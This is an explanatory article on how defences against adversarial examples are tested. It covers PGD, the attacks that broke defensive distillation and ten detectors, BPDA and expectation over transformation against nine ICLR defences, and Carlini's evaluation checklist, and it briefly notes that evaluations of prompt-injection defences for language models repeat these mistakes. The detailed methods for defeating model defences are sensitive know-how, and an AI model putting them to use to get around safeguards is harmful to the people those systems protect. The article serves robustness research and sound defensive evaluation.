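# Testing defences against adversarial examples: adaptive attacks, sanity checks and stronger adversaries

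## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers have made adversarial examples for malware detectors, speech recognisers and language software, but much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. A defence is a way of building or training a model so that it still answers correctly on such inputs. In a robustness evaluation, researchers test a defence by attacking the defended model and counting how often it still gives the right answer. The result is harder to interpret than an ordinary accuracy score.

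Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the usual example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every colour value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

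The attack works because it chooses whether to raise or lower each colour value. A network's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows whether raising each colour value would make the loss rise or fall. The "fast gradient sign" method uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and changes every value by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss. These small changes have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and sums the products, and the weights have average size *m*. If an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε*mn*. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

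### The threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, the defender's claim is either impossible or trivial to falsify. An attacker with no limits could change the classifier's answer by replacing a picture of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

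An attacker may accept any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, want one particular wrong answer. For a malware detector, only one kind of error may matter, since an attacker gains by passing off a malicious program as harmless but rarely by making a harmless program look malicious.

For images, researchers usually express the attacker's capability as a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). This is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, measured by a chosen distance. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. With colour values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and limits the total change instead. With both distances, researchers assume that a small enough change does not alter the image's true category.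 Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers face no such limit, but argue that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, and that a precise limit makes results comparable. Attacks must also stay within the claimed budget to count, so an attack at an ℓ2 distance of 3 does not break a defence that claims robustness only up to 1.5.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model and all its parameters, and so can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, possibly without confidence scores, and may have a limited number of queries. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, add a "gray-box" range in between, which includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. They describe black-box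 attacks as the most practical and full knowledge as a very strong assumption, which testers make to test against the worst case. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, also supports this assumption. It holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works, apart from a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but withstanding black-box attacks does not show that it would withstand white-box ones.

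### Three reasons to evaluate

Which threat model is adequate depends on why anyone is asking. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons.

One reason to evaluate robustness is security, which requires the assumed attacker to resemble a real one. If spammers can only send messages and see which ones get through, a test of a spam filter may reasonably assume black-box access. Limits on how much an input can change, like those used for image pixels, may not suit malware, because its author can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues are sceptical even of the field's favourite example, the doctored road sign that fools a self-driving car, because few people would make money from it.

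A robustness evaluation can also measure worst-case reliability, even when there is no attacker. For example, the builder of a car's vision system wants to know whether some unlucky combination of conditions will make it fail. The builder uses the attack to search for such combinations, so white-box access is appropriate even if no outsider will ever have it. The permitted changes should cover the conditions the car may meet.

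Random testing is no substitute for a deliberate search for failures. If a system fails on average once in a billion random trials, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million trials is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%. The tester would almost always see a perfect record and could not tell this system from one that never fails. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester would need about three billion trials.

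An attacker can shift the summing unit's output much further than random noise can, because the attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction. Suppose all *n* weights have size *m* and each input moves up or down by ε. If the moves are random, most of them cancel and the sum typically shifts by about ε*m*√*n*. If they follow the signs of the weights, it shifts by ε*mn*. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, the second shift is about 55 times the first. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise was also much less effective than adversarial examples in training. Their classifier of handwritten digits got 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples wrong. A network of this kind still got 86.2% wrong after training with random noise of the full permitted size, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

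The last reason to evaluate robustness is to compare models with people. On some tasks models match or beat human accuracy, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing. This comparison requires a perturbation budget small enough that people's answers do not change, but it does not matter whether an attacker could exploit the weakness. The comparison is loose because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, and Carlini and colleagues note that people working under time pressure appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

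### Robust accuracy and why it is hard to compute

For all three purposes the evaluator needs a worst case. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For a classifier *f* and *N* test images *xᵢ* with true labels *yᵢ*, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

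where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The sum is an ordinary average over images. The worst case sits inside the bracket, in the words "for all". Since leaving the image alone is one of the permitted changes, a picture that the model gets wrong to begin with counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean images.

A few thousand labelled images are enough to estimate clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because the model must classify every allowed version of an image correctly, and there are too many versions to test. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. With a budget of 8, each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, so it has up to 17 whole-number settings. This gives up to about 10^3,780 candidate images around a single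 original.

Mathematics can shorten the search, up to a point. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but *n* ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case. Their algorithm postpones the on-or-off decisions and often never has to make them. They used it to prove properties of prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

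Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, went further by first proving that most ReLUs stay either on or off under every change within the budget, which let them handle some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST test set, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they showed that 4.38% of the images had an adversarial example and gave each of the others a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change alters the answer. The network's robust accuracy at that budget is therefore exactly 95.62%.

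Such exact figures are rare. MNIST digits are small grey images and among the easiest datasets in the field, and Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that exact verification was often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Researchers are still extending the verification tools; *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the Reluplex method to verify convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. For most defended models, the evaluator has to run attacks and see whether they succeed.

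### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. It repeats the fast gradient sign step many times, with smaller moves:

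$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *xᵗ* is the picture after *t* steps, *L* the loss, θ the model's parameters, *y* the true label and α the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 for CIFAR-10. With this budget, an attacker may change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

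1. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 125.
2. The gradient for this value is positive, so raising it raises the loss. The value goes up by 2, to 127. The size of the gradient plays no part, only its sign.
3. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new picture. It is positive again, and the step leads to 129. That is outside the budget, so projection returns the value to 128.
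4. The other values have moved in the meantime, and the gradient for this one is now negative. The value drops to 126.

The attacker changes all 3,072 values at once in this way. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model gives a wrong answer. If it does not, the attacker can start again from another random point.

PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, while granting that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture is reasonable for networks like theirs, but it assumes that gradients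 are useful for finding adversarial examples. That assumption fails under gradient masking, a defect in which the gradients mislead or stop an attack although adversarial examples still exist.

### What a failed attack shows

Anyone can check a successful attack by feeding the altered picture to the model, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may be lower.

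Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's robustness, and stronger attacks tighten it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign attack. With the same perturbation budget, seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. Only the last figure is worth quoting as an estimate of the network's robustness, and even that is an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues' exact method found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did on the networks they examined, so attacks can overstate robustness even when nobody has tried to obstruct them.

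Sometimes the reported accuracy cannot be a measure of the model's robustness. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.7, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. The evaluation had used only the fast gradient sign attack, so the 70% reflected the weakness of that attack.

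A high score may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. Testing on more images does not shrink this difference, because a weak attack can only overstate robustness. One defence that removes noise from images before classifying them had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but 0% under an attack by Uesato and colleagues. The measured accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues stayed at 47%, which is better evidence of robustness than the denoiser ever had, though still not proof.

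Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. That person is commonly the defence's own inventor, who has little reason to look for the error. Uesato and colleagues suggest that evaluators first ask whether their attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had them. This is easier to answer than whether the model has any, which evaluators usually cannot determine.

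## 2016 to 2018: attacks built for the defence replace fixed attacks

From 2016 to 2018, researchers proposed many defences and usually tested them with existing attacks. Many defences passed these tests but failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. The best-known early case is defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores are called logits. Dividing them by a "temperature" *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even:

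$$\operatorname{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network at a high temperature. They used its output probabilities (for example, 80% a seven and 20% a one) as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, then ran the second network at temperature 1. Distillation reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It could also shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to small changes in its input.

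*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the defence's apparent success to gradients that the computer rounds to zero. Training divides the logits by *T*, so the network learns to make them about *T* times larger. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network, and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. The logits stay this large when the network runs at temperature 1. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 5 in an ordinary network, so that the wrong answer is e⁻⁵ times as probable, or 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit number cannot hold anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

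The main repair was to divide the logits by *T* again before computing the gradient. With two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded on 86% and altered 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the network harder to attack.

A second paper by the same pair, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate had fallen steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which had looked like strong evidence for the defence. The paper found that under the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05), so raising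 the temperature had only made the old attack fail more often. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign attack work.

Some of the inventors of distillation had already found a way around it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and others, describes an attacker who trains a substitute network on the target's outputs, attacks the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often "transfer" from one model to another. The fast gradient sign attack failed when run directly on a distilled network, but worked through a substitute at every distillation temperature tested. The paper's term for this kind of defence is gradient masking, because it hides the model's gradients but leaves weaknesses that an attacker can still exploit with gradients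 from another model.

### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has to train a copy on other data.

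Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed even against the attacker who knew nothing of them, simply because this attacker used a stronger standard attack. The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten, in several cases by folding the detector into the classifier. Suppose the classifier has *N* classes with logits *Z(x)ᵢ*, and the detector's score *D(x)* is positive when it flags an image. The attacker builds a combined classifier with one extra class:

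$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the detector flags the image, the extra class gets the highest score. An ordinary attack on *G* that targets one of the original classes therefore produces an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector.

The three detectors that used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples were the least effective. One caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not know about the detector. The fully informed attacker still succeeded every time, and had to change the images only 10% more than without the defence (an average ℓ2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05). A detector that took its input from the classifier's inner layers forced the attacker to change CIFAR-10 images 34% more, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

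Another three defences used principal component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. One detected adversarial digits by checking for the least important patterns, which they contain more of than natural digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black until an attack leaves faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Another defence kept only the 25 most important patterns. This made a simple network nearly three times as hard to attack, but an undefended convolutional network was harder still. The last defence, applied to inner layers, flagged 62% of adversarial digits but also 37% of natural ones.

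Two detectors used statistical tests. One compared whole sets of images, and could not tell adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones even with 10,000 of them. The other used the network's last hidden layer to measure how closely an image resembles the training images of its class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. This detector did better on MNIST, where it raised the change an attack needed from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something odd.

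The remaining two detectors altered the computation. One blurred the image before classification, which gave no protection against an informed attacker, who could compute gradients through the blur as through any other layer. The other ran the classifier repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Attacking the combined classifier *G* did not work well against this detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks, because it measured variation using probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude and make gradient descent perform badly. Carlini and Wagner then drew several fixed versions of the random network and searched for an image that all of them would misclassify. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the image had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but they were still invisible. Carlini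 and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken".

An evaluator who had stopped after the first tailored attack would have reported that the detector caught most attacks. The attacker needed to know about the defence and also find out why the first attempt had failed.

### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences to see whether several that each stop some attacks could together stop nearly all. It distinguished a "static" adversary, who uses existing methods and is unaware of the defence, from an "adaptive" one, who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

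The first combination, feature squeezing, classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer colour levels, and after smoothing. If the results differ too much, it rejects the image. Its reported accuracy in telling static attacks from harmless images was 99.74%. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST, the attack needed changes 23% larger than those that defeated colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the three results agreed more closely, on average, for adversarial images than for untouched ones.

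The second combination consisted of one general classifier and many specialists trained on subsets of the classes. It raised the change needed to fool the defence by 6%. For the third, He and colleagues joined three of the detectors from the study of ten, and the change needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see. They suggest that the detectors added little to each other partly because adversarial examples transfer between them. Examples made for either of the two neural-network detectors also fooled the third, a statistical one, more than 90% of the time.

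When He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing, they left colour reduction out of their gradient calculation because rounding colours destroys the gradient. They used gradients from the other versions of the image, then checked whether the resulting attack still worked after rounding. A more general method appeared the next year.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued for high robustness to white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the way someone designed the defence. It comes in three kinds:

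- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or point the wrong way, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence runs a long chain of computations. The gradient is a product with a factor for each step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000.

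The study also lists warning signs. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one. Many small steps should beat one large step. A bigger budget should raise the attack success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring it to 100%. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack is not working. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

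Some were visible in the defenders' own results. One ICLR defence, thermometer encoding, kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. An attack with an unlimited budget fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN, another ICLR defence, on fewer than 5% of images.

### Approximating a step on the backward pass

A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from input to output. To obtain the gradient, the computer works backwards through the same steps and multiplies their derivatives. Suppose a defence processes the image with a function *g* and then classifies the result with *f*. If *g* involves rounding, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole defence is zero there too.

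But *g(x)* has to stay close to *x*, or the classifier would lose accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker can therefore pretend, on the backward pass only, that *g* changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a troublesome layer *fⁱ* anywhere in the network, the attacker finds a smooth function *g* with *g(x)* ≈ *fⁱ(x)*, then uses *fⁱ* itself in the forward pass and the derivative of *g* in the backward pass.

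In a simple example, a model takes a single number as input. The defence rounds the input to the nearest 0.1, and the model answers "positive" if the result is 0.5 or above. With an input of 0.52 and a budget of 0.08, the attacker may choose any value from 0.44 to 0.60.

1. The defence rounds 0.52 to 0.5, and the model answers "positive".
2. Moving the input slightly, to 0.51 or 0.53, still gives 0.5. The true gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent makes no move at all.
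3. The attacker now treats rounding as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. A lower input brings the model closer to the wrong answer, so the attack moves down.
4. With steps of 0.02 it reaches 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, all of which the defence still rounds to 0.5. The fourth step reaches 0.44, which the defence rounds to 0.4, and the model answers "negative".

The adversarial example was within the budget all along. Random guessing would also have found it, because one-sixteenth of the permitted range lies below 0.45, but guessing does not work when a model has thousands of inputs.

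When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the real step with the approximation on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each update is slightly wrong.

Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the slope without derivatives. They ran the model at two points, a small distance δ either side of the current input in a random direction. With δ = 0.05, the example above gives 0.57 and 0.47, which round to 0.6 and 0.5. The rounded value changes by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1, so the estimated slope is 1, the same as the identity gives. This method reduced three of the same ICLR defences to below 10% accuracy, so two teams using different techniques had reached the same conclusion about them.

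### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Attacks can be adapted to random defences with a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues originally developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They designed the colouring of a toy turtle by averaging over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, then 3D-printed the turtle. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only two.

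The same calculation works when the defender is the one who transforms the image. Let *t* be a random transformation from the set *T* that the defence uses. The attacker follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients, and estimates it from *k* random samples at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

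One ICLR defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its inventors had attacked only a small fixed selection of these and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made a broader attack practical by sampling combinations instead of going through them all. The model's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

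### The nine ICLR defences

The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that had obfuscated gradients, and partly broke the seventh. The budget differs between defences, so the rows in this table cannot be used to rank them.

| Defence | Gradients | Original result | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros) | Shattered | 50% accuracy; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training |
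| Input transformations (such as compression, or rebuilding the image from clean patches) | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector that uses distances to neighbouring examples) | Shattered | Inventors' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off units at random) | Stochastic | Inventors tested one-step attacks only | 0% (later corrected to 0.1%) |
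| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image by the nearest one a generator can produce) | Vanishing or exploding | Attack fooled under 5% of images | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Not obfuscated | 46% accuracy | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | 16% accuracy | 15% |

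Both defences that held train the network on adversarial examples. The first is the method of Mądry and colleagues, who had checked for all the warning signs in their evaluation. The inventors of the second had tested it properly with a strong iterative attack and made only a modest claim for it. When the inventors of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because they had trained the network against a weak attack.

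Defense-GAN partly withstood attack because it is imprecise. To avoid the long chain of computations, the attackers used a third repair, reparameterisation. They searched only among images that the generator could produce and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged, but the real one finds the nearest such image only approximately, and its errors altered the examples enough that they no longer worked. The attackers then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

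Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the 2018 study behind the row for stochastic activation pruning had attacked a faulty copy of the defence. The copy omitted a step in which the original averages its answer over many random runs. The published attack mostly failed against a correct version, with a targeted success rate below 50% even after more than 10,000 iterations. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which is one of the warning signs. Dhillon and Carlini therefore took the gradients from the undefended network while running the real defence forwards, a form of BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This supported the 2018 conclusion that the defence was ineffective, although the original evidence for it had been wrong. They found the error only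 because both sides had released their code, and they warn that careless use of BPDA often weakens an attack.

### What an adaptive attack is, and how much to demand

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. They compare a final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers set aside until the model is finished. If the defender changes the defence after the attack, the attacker must start again with the new version.

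Running several attacks tests a defence better than running one, provided the evaluator combines the results correctly. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces accuracy to 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends taking the best attack for each image before averaging.

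Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a cipher to illustrate the problem with relying on fixed attacks. Someone breaks a code that shifts every letter by 13 places, so its designer changes the shift to 14. The old attack now fails, but the code is no safer. There are likewise thousands of ways to make a particular attack on a neural network fail. Carlini adds that well over half of the more than 200 defence papers then online already worked against existing attacks, so another such result would show nothing new. Even so, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) finds that many academic evaluations of defences for language models still use non-adaptive attacks, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that the field is repeating its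 earlier mistake.

Defenders can fairly complain that testing with attacks built for the defence has no end. Carlini writes that "all attacks that might work must be shown to be ineffective", and Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Because an attacker needs only one success, the defender has to rule out every method, including those that nobody has invented. There is also no recipe for designing these attacks, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes inventing new ways to manipulate a defence as "intractable to automate yet". Defenders who try in good faith to break their own defence may still miss its weakness. The inventors of the neighbour-distance detector tried an adaptive attack, but it failed because gradient descent could not optimise the term they had added. The detector was then passed 97% of the time by adversarial examples that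 were made without regard to it and that the model misclassified with high confidence.

No series of failed attacks can prove that a defence is robust, but that does not make fixed attacks any more informative. The demand for attacks built for the defence is open-ended because a defender who reports robust accuracy is making a claim about attacks that nobody has tried. Defenders may narrow the claim by choosing a different threat model, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

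Carlini and Wagner conceded in 2016 that nobody can test against all future attacks. Instead, they asked evaluators to find out why an attack fails and to look for a reason to think that no one could adapt it. For distillation, that would have meant asking why the gradients were zero. This approach still depends heavily on the evaluator's skill, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later showed by examining thirteen more defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tried to make the task more definite with a checklist.

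## 2019: the checklist of sanity tests

Carlini and colleagues published the checklist in February 2019 to replace a page of advice that Carlini posted the year before. They included an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw. Some items are general good practice, such as stating a threat model and releasing code. Most of the others are sanity tests, which evaluators can run on their own attacks and reviewers can often apply to a table of results. Several of these tests build on warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018.

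Nearly all of these tests compare two attacks, because evaluators don't know the model's true robust accuracy but often know which attack should do better. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, its best result cannot be worse. When the stronger attack does worse in an experiment, it has missed adversarial examples, and the accuracy measured with it is too high.

### What should happen, and what a failure means

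An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step, because it can recompute the gradient and adjust its direction after each step. If it does not, either the later gradients are misleading or the step size is wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should move mostly in the attacker's favour, and if it does not, smaller steps may help. Finding that many steps beat one means little, because the one-step fast gradient sign attack is weak and some models resist it only because their gradients are masked close to each image.

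A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, since every change that fits a budget of 0.2 also fits a budget of 0.6. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2 in the results of DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Carlini attributed this to the experiment's design, which computed attacks on undefended models and then replayed them against defended ones.

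With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture grey. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to plot accuracy against budget, increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an ensemble of networks, based on error-correcting codes, that kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. Its inventors took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy at that budget should have fallen to 10%, the level of guessing. The implementation took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Once the attackers removed those operations and refined the attack, accuracy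 at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

The same study found that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes failed in the evaluation of a detector for speech recognisers, even though such an attacker could cover the recording with noise. A new implementation of much the same attack succeeded every time. For unlimited attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change needed instead of the success rate. Here the median was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser, so the detector had added very little protection.

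White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, transfer attacks and random noise, because a white-box attacker can use those methods too. If white-box attacks do worse, the model is probably masking its gradients. For this comparison, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one black-box attack that uses the model's confidence values and one that uses only its final answer. The second needs many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident. The transfer attack should use a substitute model as similar to the defended one as possible, such as the same network without the defence. For the noise test, they suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

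Random noise can reveal unexpected faults in a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, standard gradient attacks failed against a defence built from generative models, but a few thousand random attempts reduced its MNIST accuracy below 50%. The classifier was randomised and misclassified even unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, someone who submits the same image 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

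Doubling the number of steps should not improve the attack. If it does, the attack stopped before it converged. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues mention one case that took a million white-box steps. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

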